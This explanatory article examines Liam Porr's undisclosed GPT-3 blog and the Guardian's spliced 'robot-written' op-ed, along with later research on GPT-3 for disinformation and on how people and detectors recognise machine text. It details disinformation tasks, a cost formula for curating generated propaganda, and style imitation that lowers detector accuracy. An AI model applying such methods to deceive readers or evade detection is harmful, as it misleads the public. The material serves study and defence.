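# Liam Porr's GPT-3 Blog and the Guardian Op-Ed as Evidence About Machine-Written Text

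## GPT-2's staged release and Porr's two GPT-3 experiments

In the summer of 2020 Liam Porr, a computer science student at the University of California, Berkeley, ran a blog written almost entirely by GPT-3, OpenAI's text-generating program, without telling his readers. One post reached first place on Hacker News, a forum where people in the technology industry share and vote on links. That September Porr used GPT-3 again to produce material for a Guardian opinion piece, which ran under a headline crediting the entire article to a robot. Commentators soon cited both episodes in arguments about disinformation, spam, and whether publishers should tell readers when a machine wrote the text.

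GPT-3 and its predecessor GPT-2 are language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. To generate text, the model assigns a probability to each candidate for the next word, and the software picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process. The text a person supplies at the start is called the prompt, and it can be an opening to continue or an instruction to follow. The text generated in response is called the output. Because the software picks words partly by chance, the same prompt can produce many different outputs.

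GPT-2's samples varied a good deal in quality. OpenAI wrote in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post that introduced the model, that getting a good sample took a few tries. About half the outputs were reasonable on subjects that came up often in the training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but the model could do badly on technical or obscure subjects. OpenAI picked its published samples by hand and disclosed this in a footnote. Both of Porr's projects also involved human selection, in which people chose the best outputs, or the best parts of them, before publication.

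### OpenAI withholds GPT-2, then releases it

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), more than ten times as many as the previous version, and was trained on 8 million web pages. AI researchers at the time usually shared their trained models, but OpenAI released a technical paper and a much smaller version of GPT-2, and withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset.

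OpenAI's stated reason was fear of malicious use. It could imagine people using the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, mass-produce abusive or faked social media posts, and automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). The lab's longer report that August, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), covers the same misuses and considers what types of actor might attempt them.

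OpenAI described its decision to release GPT-2 in stages as an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It also conceded that some researchers could rebuild the model. It hoped to give the field time to debate when to publish risky work, a question that researchers in biotechnology and computer security had been debating for years.

The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academics who study language processing had reacted largely negatively. They complained that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to keep it secret except to generate media hype. Howard, who had helped develop some of the techniques behind such models, agreed that GPT-2 involved no real leap in method, but he didn't dismiss it. Every layperson he had talked to about it was amazed, and he thought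 that showing something can be done is often the most important step in a technology.

Howard was less sure about withholding the model. OpenAI's previous model had taken eight graphics processors a month to train. He assumed that a model ten times the size would need eighty for the same month, which would cost about $50,000 to rent, or perhaps double that after trial and error. Secrecy would therefore delay a copy by a couple of months. He approved of the delay because people who find a flaw in computer security are expected to help others prepare before they publish the details, and he wanted AI researchers to follow the same custom. But he thought the most likely abuser was a foreign government trying to swing an election, and a cost of $100,000 would not stop one. It would stop small organisations, including many that might build defences. When asked whether OpenAI should release the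 model, he said he didn't know.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, criticized OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing up the hints. It took no position on whether OpenAI should have held the model back.

In May 2019 OpenAI settled on what it called staged release. It would publish a family of models in steps, smaller ones first, and look for signs of misuse after each step. It would also share the larger versions privately with partners who were studying the risks. *GPT-3 What’s it good for*, a later scholarly overview, gives the sequence as 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. (OpenAI's own May update has slightly lower figures for the first two, 117 and 345 million.)

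By the August release, some people in the field still regarded OpenAI's original decision to withhold GPT-2 as a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). Several groups had since replicated the model, so critics could also argue that withholding it was pointless. Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate who had recreated GPT-2 and made his version public, argued that the policy slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for detecting the text they produced. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, saw little use in staging the release of something so easy to copy, though she thought the precedent might help later projects. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, defended the staged release for a similar reason. He said that a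 field expecting to handle much more powerful systems would need historical examples of careful release, and that OpenAI was creating one because none existed.

OpenAI released the full model in November 2019. Other developers had released larger language models since August, but the lab kept to its schedule to provide a complete test case of a staged release. The best-known finding in OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* is that the lab had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far." It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code, documentation or instances of misuse. The lab added that it could not be aware of every threat.

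Some of the other findings were less reassuring. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda, and had made versions for white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist positions. Partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's texts. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter version 6.07. OpenAI reasoned that releasing the full model would add little risk because it was barely more convincing than the 774-million-parameter version, which was already public. This argument applies only to the final release and depends on the earlier ones having been safe.

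### GPT-3's private beta

OpenAI released GPT-3 differently, offering it in June 2020 through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send a prompt to OpenAI's computers and receive an output. The model itself stays on OpenAI's computers. Access was limited at first. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) describes a free private beta, a trial for selected users, that was planned to last two months.

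OpenAI gave three reasons for the change. Selling access would help pay for its research. The models were so large and costly to run that few outside big companies could have used them. And an API made it easier to respond to misuse, because OpenAI could widen access gradually and adjust it if an application proved harmful, whereas nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The company promised to cut off access for uses it called obviously harmful, such as harassment, spam, radicalization and astroturfing (faking grassroots support), as quoted in Gilbane's *OpenAI releases API for a general purpose text in text out interface* (2020).

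The API let OpenAI see how people used GPT-3, whereas with GPT-2 it could only search for traces of misuse out in the world. About two years later, OpenAI wrote in *Language model safety and misuse* that misuse of the API had often taken forms other than those it had feared most.

### The blog

Porr was not among the selected users. He applied for access and, while he waited, asked around Berkeley's AI community until he found a PhD student who had it and would help. The student would not share his API keys, the credentials that let a program call the model, so Porr wrote a small script for him to run, sent him the prompts, and messaged him when the settings needed changing. Porr later told MIT Technology Review that perhaps a couple of hours passed between his having the idea and the first post going viral.

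The blog was on Substack, a newsletter and blogging service, and its author went by Adolos. The name came from Dolos, a Greek god of deception, according to Input's *AI is finally coming for my job*.

Porr began each post by writing a headline similar to those doing well on Hacker News and the blogging site Medium. One was "Boldness and creativity trumps intelligence." He also wrote the introduction and added a photo. GPT-3 received the headline and introduction as its prompt, and the script returned several finished versions of the article. Porr posted one, which TechTalks' *An AI-written blog highlights bad human judgment on GPT-3* describes as the best of them. None of the accounts gives the number he discarded.

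Porr said GPT-3 was good at "pretty language" and not very good at being logical and rational, so he kept to productivity and self-help, a popular kind of blogging that does not call for rigorous argument. GPT-3 produced nothing usable from a few of his headlines, but he found the process easy as long as he stayed on those topics. He admitted that the posts had lapses of logic, repeated themselves and tended to drift off topic.

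Porr published new posts almost every day. Porr renamed the blog that September, and it survives as *Nothing but Words* (2020). Its archive has entries for 26, 27, 28 and 31 July and 1 August, including "The reading habits of successful people" and "The link between exercise and productivity". The first post, "Feeling unproductive? Maybe you should stop overthinking", from mid-July, became famous. It reached the top of Hacker News and received 198 points and 71 comments.

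Porr reported that the blog drew more than 26,000 visitors over two weeks and had about 60 subscribers at the end. TechTalks repeats the totals but assigns them to a single week. Porr's timeframe is preferable because he ran the blog and the dates of the posts fit it. The visitor count covers all the posts, not just the Hacker News hit.

A few readers guessed that GPT-3 had written the posts. In the confession that ended the project, Porr first wrote that only one person had noticed, then corrected himself a few paragraphs later. One reader had contacted him to ask whether GPT-3 was writing the articles. Several Hacker News commenters had also guessed it. MIT Technology Review counted three or four among the dozens who discussed the top post. Other users voted those comments down. One sceptic wrote that the post was the work of GPT-3 or "the human equivalent", with nothing of substance in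 it, and another user scolded him for hitting below the belt and told him to be civil.

The accounts also differ on how much Porr edited. MIT Technology Review reported that the first post and every one after it was a direct copy of an output. Porr wrote in a footnote that he had left the text as unedited as possible, but occasionally changed small things that would have revealed that a machine wrote it, such as simple grammatical errors and a Bob Dylan quotation that GPT-3 had credited to Emerson. TechTalks agrees with the footnote, reporting that he copied the text "with very little editing". Porr had good reason to present the posts as untouched, so his admission that he made changes is probably accurate, though it doesn't identify which posts he changed.

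Porr ended the experiment on 3 August 2020 with two posts. On the Adolos blog he published "What I would do with GPT-3 if I had no ethics", which described the procedure as if it were hypothetical. On his personal site he said outright what he had done. He explained that he wanted to prove GPT-3's writing could pass as human, because people talked about GPT-3 as a novelty and he doubted they would believe it could change how people write until they had seen this happen. Another blogger, Manuel Araoz, had already published an article by GPT-3 but had revealed this to his readers. Porr thought the reveal had made that article interesting, and he wanted to know how GPT-3's text would do without one.

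Porr expected some people to be angry that he had tricked them. In his defence, he wrote that the private beta existed so the community could show OpenAI which uses to encourage and which to look out for. But OpenAI (2020) had said it would end access for uses that caused people physical or mental harm, including "intentional deception". It is debatable whether a self-help blog under a pen name causes such harm. When the story came out, Porr was still waiting for his own access and wondered aloud whether OpenAI was upset with him.

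### The Guardian op-ed

Porr's second project began when Amana Fontanella-Khan, who ran the opinion section of Guardian US, read a bedtime story written by an AI and wanted to commission a column from one. She told Tobitt (2020), in *Guardian opinion editor was ‘blown away’ by AI-written comment piece*, that she worked with Porr, by then known for the blog. The article appeared on Tuesday 8 September 2020 with the headline "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" By that Friday, readers had shared it more than 46,000 times, and it was among the site's ten most-read pieces.

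The prompt supplied both the column's thesis and its narrator. It asked GPT-3 for a 500-word op-ed, in simple and concise language, on "why humans have nothing to fear from AI". It also included a short first-person introduction in which the supposed author says that it is here to convince readers not to worry, that artificial intelligence will not destroy humans, and that readers should believe this.

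Porr generated eight articles because the quality of GPT-3's work varied. Fontanella-Khan combined the parts she considered most thought-provoking into a single text. She thought running just one article would have been fine, but it would have lost the range of the others, which made different arguments and which she found cheeky in some places and earnest in others. Printing all eight seemed like too much. She also wanted to treat the piece like any other submission to the desk, where editors pull out the best arguments from a writer's draft. She said the result was representative of the best that GPT-3 could do.

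Porr described it in much the same way on a podcast that Smith later wrote up for *California*, a magazine about Berkeley. He said all the content came from GPT-3's outputs, "but not verbatim", because the Guardian's editors had spliced the best ones together. "All" is slightly too strong, because the passage Smith quotes from the published column includes the sentences about not worrying and believing the author, which people had written for the prompt.

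The Guardian disclosed most of this in an editor's note at the end of the article. The Next Web's *The Guardian’s GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020) points out that this was a long way from the headline's claim about the "entire" article. In the note, the Guardian gave the instructions and said that its own staff had written the prompts, which Porr fed to the model. It also said that the model had produced eight outputs and that the published text drew on all of them. RMIT, an Australian university that published an explanation of the article, adds that the editors had cut lines and reordered some passages. The Guardian wrote that the piece "took less time to edit than many human op-eds," a line that Futurism highlighted.

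The Guardian later published a step-by-step guide to how it had edited the piece, which differs from the note on, among other things, who wrote the prompts. The note credits them to the Guardian, but according to the guide, Porr added one himself. The correction is small, but it means the person operating the model also helped decide what it was asked to write.

The note and the guide also differ in how they describe the raw outputs. According to Bailey's *A Robot Didn't Write This Article*, the Guardian said in the note that each of the eight essays was "unique, interesting" and that it could have run any one of them whole. In the guide, the Guardian acknowledged that some of the outputs contained gibberish. Both statements could be true if the gibberish came in short stretches that any editor would cut, but then the essays were not fit to run unedited. The eight outputs would settle the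 matter, but the Guardian did not print them alongside the column.

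## What critics and researchers took the two cases to show, 2020–2023

Press coverage in August 2020 treated Porr's blog as proof that GPT-3 could fool people. The headline of Business Insider's *A fake blog written by AI shot to the top* (2020) attributed the post's success on Hacker News to people who "thought it was real", and the article added that several people had subscribed believing Porr wrote the posts himself. The Loop's *College kid uses AI to create fake blog* (2020) concluded that nobody could tell machine-written text from human writing anymore, at least without looking hard. But Porr's evidence was visits, votes, subscriptions and comments, and only the comments give any direct sign of what readers believed.

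### Objections to the blog

Ben Dickson set out the objections on TechTalks later that month. A visit shows only that someone clicked on a headline, and Porr had written the headlines himself. Dickson thought many visitors had probably found the writing poor and left. Others might have suspected a machine but not said so, since few people bother to report the faults of an anonymous new blog. Dickson also searched Twitter for links to the site and found that most of the accounts sharing the famous post when it appeared in mid-July were bots that track the top posts on Hacker News. The other posts had very few shares.

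Only one of the 22 comment threads in the Hacker News discussion included a user endorsing the article's points. Most commenters wrote about their own trouble getting things done, and some argued about the title. Dickson concluded that people had voted for the topic rather than the writing. He also thought that users who suspected GPT-3 were downvoted because people were enjoying the conversation and wanted it to stay civil. His count is good evidence that the votes weren't praise for GPT-3's prose. It is weaker evidence that readers saw through the post, because someone who skips the article to talk about procrastination has probably not wondered who wrote it.

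Subscriptions are a slightly better measure of interest, because subscribing takes more commitment than clicking. Only 60 of the 26,000 visitors subscribed, or 0.23%, so very few wanted more of the blog. Most people who read a dull post by a human don't subscribe either, so the low rate doesn't show that the other visitors recognized the text as machine-written. Someone who suspected GPT-3 might also have subscribed to see what came next, so the 60 subscribers can't be treated as a count of deceived readers. Interpreting the rate would require a comparison with a similar blog by a human writer, with equally catchy headlines and a post at the top of Hacker News, which Porr didn't have.

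Porr had not published enough detail for anyone to repeat the experiment. Dickson listed what was missing: the setting that controls how random the model's word choices are, the length of the responses, and how much of each introduction Porr had written. With these, someone with access to GPT-3 could run the same prompts and see whether the outputs were about as good. Dickson had reason to want this check, because he found the famous post coherent, like the work of an amateur writer, but the others he read were visibly worse. One commenter suggested that Porr had written the famous post himself and was crediting it to GPT-3 to watch the debate.

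Dickson also suspected human editing in a post with the sentence "Since I've started this blog I've overcome one plateau after another", reasoning that GPT-3 could not have known where its text would appear. This argument is not very convincing. The post opens by describing how hard it is to write new posts, and if Porr's introduction mentioned blogging, a model that continues text would probably continue in a blogger's voice.

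Finally, Dickson objected to the word "fake", which appeared in all the headlines he looked at. The posts gave no false account of events, and bloggers often use pen names. The word "fake" probably contributed to a mistake in the research literature a year later.

### Objections to the op-ed

The Next Web argued that it was hard to judge whether GPT-3 or the editors were mainly responsible for the op-ed, because the Guardian had not published GPT-3's eight essays. The Guardian reported that the editing was quick, but this didn't settle the question, since people had already given the model its direction by writing a detailed introduction. Martin Robbins, a science writer, compared the process to pasting together lines from dozens of spam emails and claiming that the spammers had written Hamlet. Daniel Leufer, a Mozilla fellow, said he would have liked to see the eight essays, and that splicing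 them misinformed anyone who didn't read the fine print.

Albert Fox Cahn, who ran a New York civil rights group called the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, went further in The Guardian's *A human wrote this article. You shouldn’t be scared of GPT-3*, denying that GPT-3 was an author. He argued that authorship consists of choosing the argument, perspective, goal and format, and that people had made those choices. He compared the headline to calling a car on cruise control "self-driving". He added that people had discarded nearly 90% of what GPT-3 produced.

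Dickson's figures imply that the editors cut less than Cahn claimed, though still most of the text. In TechTalks' *The Guardian’s GPT-3-written article misleads readers about AI. Here’s why*, he put the column at a little over 1,100 words and the raw material at 4,000, or eight essays of the requested 500 words. That means the editors kept about 27% and discarded about 73%. Cahn may have assumed that the column was as long as one essay, since keeping one essay in eight means discarding 87.5%. His figure would be right only if the outputs averaged roughly 1,100 to 1,400 words each, more than twice the requested length.

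Fontanella-Khan, the commissioning editor, defended this as ordinary editing. "It's what we do with human writers," she told Tobitt. Dickson disagreed, saying that none of the many publications he had worked with had ever asked him for eight versions of an article so it could pick the best parts.

Fontanella-Khan's defence works for the column as journalism, but less well for the headline, which encouraged readers to treat the column as a sample of what a robot can write. It hardly matters how much an editor changes a human op-ed, because readers aren't using it to judge whether humans can write. Charlie Beckett, who led a project on AI and journalism at the London School of Economics, called the column a reasonable piece of journalism and a great example of text generation under the control of journalists. But he found it odd that the Guardian mentioned the human prompts and editing only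 at the end, and he thought seeing the raw material would have given a more accurate picture of the software's abilities.

Dickson also doubted that GPT-3 understood what it meant for the column's narrator to promise that it had no wish to wipe out humanity, an objection that would apply even if GPT-3 had written the column alone. He cited tests by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, in which GPT-3 produced text where grape juice was deadly and the way to get a table into a room was to saw off a door. Dickson's objection is a good reason not to take the column's promises as a machine's intentions. The objection matters less for disinformation, because propaganda can work even if its writer doesn't understand it.

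### How the claims changed in citation

People who worried about disinformation soon cited the two cases, sometimes with fewer qualifications than the original accounts. In an essay for Slate, Chand Rajendra-Nicolucci of the Knight First Amendment Institute presented the blog as real-world confirmation of an OpenAI test in which people told GPT-3's news articles from human ones with only 52% accuracy. "Tens of thousands of Hacker News readers didn't suspect a thing," he wrote, adding that the few who were suspicious received downvotes. Nobody knows how many readers suspected nothing. Rajendra-Nicolucci seems to have attributed the entire blog's visitor count to Hacker News and assumed that everyone who stayed silent was fooled.

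His broader argument can still hold without the blog. He pointed out that GPT-3 could be useful to propagandists without writing a weekly column for the Atlantic. It only had to avoid raising alarms among people reading tweets, Facebook posts and little-known blogs, where it could help drown out other speech.

DiResta (2020), in *The Supply of Disinformation Will Soon Be Infinite*, cited the op-ed but not the blog. DiResta, who studied influence campaigns at the Stanford Internet Observatory, treated the editors' work in assembling the op-ed as part of the danger. She gave the example of "Alice Donovan", a freelance journalist invented by Russian military intelligence, who placed articles with left-leaning websites. Editors at one site discovered that some of Donovan's articles were plagiarized, which helped to expose a wider network of invented journalists. DiResta warned that GPT-3 could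 give propagandists any number of original drafts for a person to polish and post.

In May 2021 CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, published *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, a study of whether GPT-3 could write disinformation. Its summary lists among GPT-3's achievements that it "drafted an op-ed that was commissioned by The Guardian". "Drafted" is fair, although the summary doesn't mention that editors spliced the op-ed together from several outputs. The researchers used the op-ed mainly to introduce their question, reasoning that if GPT-3 could draft op-eds, perhaps it could also draft misleading tweets.

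To find out, they gave GPT-3 six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. They studied it as part of a human-machine team, in which a person writes the prompts and selects or edits the outputs.

| Task | What the text had to do | CSET's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Reiteration | Repeat a theme, such as climate change denial, in many short messages | Excellent, with little human involvement |
| Elaboration | Develop a headline into a medium-length story with a given worldview | Good, and consistent after extra training |
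| Manipulation | Rewrite a news article from a different point of view | Reasonably good, in a small study |
| Seeding | Invent material for new conspiracy theories | Imitated the style of QAnon easily; effect on followers unclear |
| Wedging | Address members of a group so as to provoke action or division | Credible messages within minutes from a human-machine team, but with stereotypes and racist language |
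| Persuasion | Change people's views on a political issue | Messages from a human-machine team shifted survey answers |

The most striking result came from the persuasion task, in which the share of respondents opposed to sanctions against China doubled after they saw five short messages on the subject that GPT-3 had written and people had selected. This is stronger evidence than anything from Porr's blog, because the researchers measured opinions. But it comes from a survey, where respondents were shown the messages directly and nobody argued against them.

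The study also found that GPT-3's weaknesses mattered less in disinformation than elsewhere. In a passage quoted by Vice, the researchers wrote that GPT-3's outputs often suited the vague and sometimes nonsensical style of QAnon, an American conspiracy theory, and that false statements were hardly a drawback. According to Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021), they thought no existing autonomous system could replace the entire Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that ran a disinformation campaign during the 2016 US election. They expected GPT-3 instead to help people produce far more messages of moderate to high quality. Because the text blended in so well with human writing, they advised defenders to target the fake accounts that spread it rather than try to work out who or what had written it.

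Some press coverage was less cautious. Route Fifty's *Report Highlights How AI Could Amplify Future Disinformation Campaigns* (2021) described the op-ed as "the first article written entirely by AI", but Porr's blog came weeks earlier and the op-ed was not entirely AI-written.

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) described the blog even less accurately. In this survey of 21 risks, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, mostly researchers at the AI company DeepMind, wrote that a college student had demonstrated that GPT-3 "could be used to write compelling fake news". They gave the post that topped Hacker News as the example, but that post was self-help advice about overthinking.

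The survey's source was the MIT Technology Review article, whose opening, as quoted by The Loop, describes "an entirely fake blog under a fake name". The article uses "fake" to refer to the blog's invented author, while the survey uses it to refer to the content. Weidinger and colleagues define disinformation as false information created with the intent to mislead, and productivity tips under a pen name don't fit that definition well.

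The mistake seems to have done little damage to their conclusions. They marked each risk as "observed" or "anticipated", and despite the blog they marked disinformation as anticipated and noted that its likelihood needed further analysis. They also cited research in which fake news from simpler language models had passed as human-written, which supports the claim better than the blog does. They allowed that a propagandist might choose from hundreds of samples instead of publishing whatever the model produced.

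Raterink (2021), in *Assessing the risks of language model “deepfakes” to democracy*, discussed the same threat without mentioning the blog or the op-ed. He warned that the most notorious examples of machine-written text are often "not first attempts", which is true of the op-ed and probably of the blog. He also complained that researchers rarely studied how such text would perform on actual platforms, where companies look for bots and remove accounts. The blog did reach a real forum, but a harmless post about productivity gave moderators little reason to intervene. Raterink added that synthetic text had no impact on the 2020 US election. Verified political and media figures had spread most of the misleading content, and he suggested that propagandists might get more for their money from them than from bots.

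*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) doesn't cite Porr's cases either. Its examples are closer to real influence campaigns. In 2019 a Harvard medical student submitted GPT-2 comments to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme as if ordinary citizens had written them, and volunteers later could not tell them from human comments. Another researcher trained a model on posts from the forum 4chan and posted more than 30,000 of its outputs there. Unlike Porr's blog, the Idaho comments entered an official political process and the 4chan experiment tested posting in bulk.

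### Why selection matters less for misuse

Because people selected the output in both of Porr's cases, neither is good evidence of what GPT-3 could do unaided. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the Guardian's eight outputs independently had a one-in-five chance of being good enough to publish. The chance that all eight would fail is 0.8⁸, or about 17%, which leaves an 83% chance of at least one good essay. A model that almost always wrote publishable essays would succeed close to 100% of the time. One published column therefore does little to distinguish a reliable model from one that fails four times in five. The Guardian's editors improved the odds further by combining the best parts of several essays.

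But a propagandist can select outputs too. The risk of misuse depends on how well the model performs with a competent operator, so a test that forbade selection would underestimate the threat. A later experiment supports this. Stanford HAI's *AI Generated Propaganda* (2024) describes how researchers had GPT-3 write articles on the same topics as six articles from real covert foreign campaigns. American survey participants found GPT-3's articles nearly as persuasive as the originals. *How Persuasive Is AI-generated Propaganda?* reports that editing the prompts or curating the outputs made GPT-3's articles more persuasive still and, under certain conditions, as persuasive as the originals.

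Selection does cost time, and Goldstein and colleagues worked out when it is worth paying for. Let $w$ be the hourly wage, $L_h$ the number of posts a person can write in an hour, $L_r$ the number of machine-written drafts a person can review in an hour, and $p$ the share of drafts that are usable. A human-written post costs $w/L_h$. To get one usable post from the model, someone has to review $1/p$ drafts on average, and each review costs $w/L_r$. There is also the cost of generating each draft, but this can be negligible if the propagandist uses a public model or spreads the cost of training one over enough campaigns. The model is then cheaper when

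$$\frac{L_r}{L_h} > \frac{1}{p}$$

Machine drafts save money when a person can find a usable one in less time than it would take to write one. Goldstein and colleagues give the example of a model whose drafts are usable more than 20% of the time, which saves money as long as a person can read at least five posts in the time it takes to write one.

In a hypothetical example, a worker earns $12 an hour and can either write 6 posts or review 60 of the model's drafts in that time. A post written by hand costs $2. If one draft in five is usable, an hour of reviewing yields 12 posts at $1 each. If only one in ten is usable, the two methods cost the same. At one in twenty, an hour yields 3 posts at $4 each, so writing by hand is cheaper. The price of running the model can also matter, since at 10 cents a draft the $1 post would cost $1.50.

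The two cases lack the numbers for a real calculation. Porr didn't report how many outputs he discarded for the blog, and the Guardian's editors did more than accept or reject drafts, so their work would count as slower review. A newspaper also has to check facts, which a propagandist can skip. The formula covers only the cost of producing text, and Goldstein and colleagues treat spreading it and influencing an audience as separate problems. Porr's blog got most of its attention from one post on one forum, so it is weak evidence about whether a thousand cheap posts would find readers.

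## Controlled tests of whether readers and software recognise machine-written text

In a controlled test, researchers mix machine-written texts with texts they know people wrote, and ask readers to say which is which. Porr's blog had no human-written texts for comparison. Without them, a reader who called everything machine-written would get a perfect score without being able to tell the difference. When half the texts come from each source, guessing gives 50% accuracy, so researchers can measure how much better than chance the readers do.

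### Readers with and without experience

The 52% accuracy that Rajendra-Nicolucci cited in Slate comes from a test OpenAI ran when it introduced GPT-3 in 2020. This figure excludes "I don't know" answers. The researchers took the titles and subtitles of 25 articles from the news site Newser and had GPT-3 write an article of about 200 words for each. Participants read 25 articles, about half of them human-written, and rated how likely each was to come from a person or a machine. Other participants saw articles from a deliberately bad model, a small one with extra randomness in its word choices, and got 86% right, so people could do the task when the writing was poor enough. In a further test with articles of about 500 words, accuracy for GPT-3 was also 52%.

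OpenAI recruited 718 people for the tests with short articles and dropped 97 who failed a check question. Of the remaining 621, 71 judged articles from the full version of GPT-3, and the rest judged articles from smaller models or a deliberately bad control model. GPT-3 produced five versions of each article, and a program kept the one closest in length to the human original, so nobody chose the outputs for quality.

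Porr chose which outputs to publish, which probably made it harder for his readers to recognise them as machine-written. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites an experiment by Köbis and Mossink in which detection depended on whether the AI outputs were pre-selected or random. Accuracy also varied widely between the articles behind OpenAI's average. On the hardest one, about a split in the United Methodist Church, only 12% of the answers were correct. A person selecting outputs can look for pieces like that one.

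Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, got a similar result with more kinds of text. They asked 780 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to judge five passages each from stories, local news or recipes. Workers who saw GPT-2's text mixed with human passages were right 57.9% of the time, and those who saw GPT-3's were right 49.9% of the time, no better than chance.

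About two-thirds of the answers in the GPT-3 groups were "human", although each passage was equally likely to be by a person or GPT-3. The workers' explanations suggest that this was because they paid most attention to spelling, grammar and style, and many expected machines to be bad at these. Workers also disagreed about whether errors were a sign of a human or a machine.

Clark and colleagues then gave 1,170 other workers brief training. Accuracy was 52% after written advice, 53% after comparing pairs of human and machine texts, and 55% after three practice rounds with the answers explained. Only the improvement from the practice rounds was statistically significant, and it was not significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately.

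Long experience with language models seems to help much more. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paid freelancers to judge nonfiction articles, half of them written by newer models such as GPT-4o. Four people who didn't use language models for writing caught 56.7% of the machine-written articles but also mislabelled 52.5% of the human-written ones, so they were close to guessing, though they were confident in their answers. Five people who often used language models for writing caught 92.7% and mislabelled only 3.3%. Over five batches totalling 300 articles, their majority vote was wrong once.

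The experienced readers knew which words models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". They also knew that people make more grammatical mistakes than models do, while many of Clark's workers had assumed the opposite. But Russell and colleagues recruited four of the five because their backgrounds were similar to that of someone who had already done very well, so the result shows that some people have this skill but not how common it is. Their skill also varied, and one of the five caught none of the articles in the last batch, which OpenAI's o1-pro model had written with instructions to sound more human.

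Porr's post appeared about a month after GPT-3's private beta opened, when few people had much practice with the model. Hacker News was a likely place to find those who did, and the commenters who guessed right may have been among them.

In more recent experiments, many readers, including professionals, still perform near chance at recognising machine-written text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such experiments, lists one in which 45 psychologists and psychotherapists could not tell a model's mental-health advice from an expert's. In another, 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of machine-written academic excerpts and 64% of human-written ones.

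Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, report that 1,054 participants could not distinguish machine-written news from human-written news. This is weaker evidence than a sample of that size would normally provide, because about 98% of the items were machine-written, leaving very few human texts for comparison, and the models were no newer than GPT-4o. The totals are also hard to reconcile. The paper reports 2,318 judgments and a minimum of five per participant, but 1,054 participants would then have made at least 5,270.

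### How detectors work

Statistical detectors exploit the way language models generate text. The software usually picks words to which the model gives a high probability, because picking improbable ones makes the text less coherent. People use improbable words more often. A statistical detector therefore runs a language model over a finished text and checks how predictable each word was. One simple score is the average log-probability of the words:

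$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $N$ is the number of words and $p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$ is the probability the model assigns to the $i$-th word given the words before it. The score is never above zero. A score closer to zero means the text is more predictable and more likely to be machine-written.

*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019), an early tool for detecting machine-written text, colours each word by its rank among a language model's predictions. Words in the top ten are green, the rest of the top hundred yellow, the rest of the top thousand red, and all others purple. GPT-2's text comes out mostly green and yellow. Words from outside the top hundred were 2.41 times as frequent in the human texts examined as in the generated ones. When 35 students judged whether short texts were machine-written, the colours raised their accuracy from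 54% to 72%.

To build a trained detector, developers collect texts labelled as human or machine-written and adjust a model until it sorts them correctly, much as they would build a spam filter. The detector doesn't need a rule about predictability and can pick up patterns that nobody has described, but it may do badly on text unlike its training examples, including text from newer language models.

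OpenAI trained its own detector on pairs of human and machine-written texts on the same topic, and released it on 31 January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), the tool recognized only 26% of the machine-written texts in a deliberately difficult English test set and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones. OpenAI warned that the tool was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters and should not be the main basis for a decision. The company withdrew it on 20 July 2023 because of low accuracy.

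### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Commercial detectors have since become much better, including on personal blogs. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on material that included 200 human blog posts from before 2020 and machine-written counterparts. None of the three wrongly flagged more than 0.5% of the human posts or missed more than 4.5% of any model's posts. An older open-source detector, trained on GPT-2's output, wrongly flagged 65% of the human posts. These are best-case figures because Jabarian and Imas tuned each detector's threshold, the score above which it calls a text machine-written, to the test texts.

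The research group Epoch AI tested three detectors at their default settings, using the versions available in June 2026. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 165 passages by well-known bloggers, and Originality.ai flagged two. All three caught every blog passage that a model had written from a short, plain prompt. When the model had first read five passages by a blogger and imitated the style, Pangram missed 4 of 99 passages, GPTZero 6 and Originality.ai 19. Porr's prompts were closer to the plain ones, so a current detector would probably have caught his posts, though Epoch AI tested much newer models than GPT-3.

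Statistical detectors do worse on imitations. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Tricks Detectors*, tested seven of them on posts in the style of particular bloggers. They measured how often a detector gave a random machine-written text a more machine-like score than a random human one; guessing would give 50%. The average was 84% for posts by the model Qwen2.5-72B but only 40%, worse than guessing, for posts by GPT-4o.

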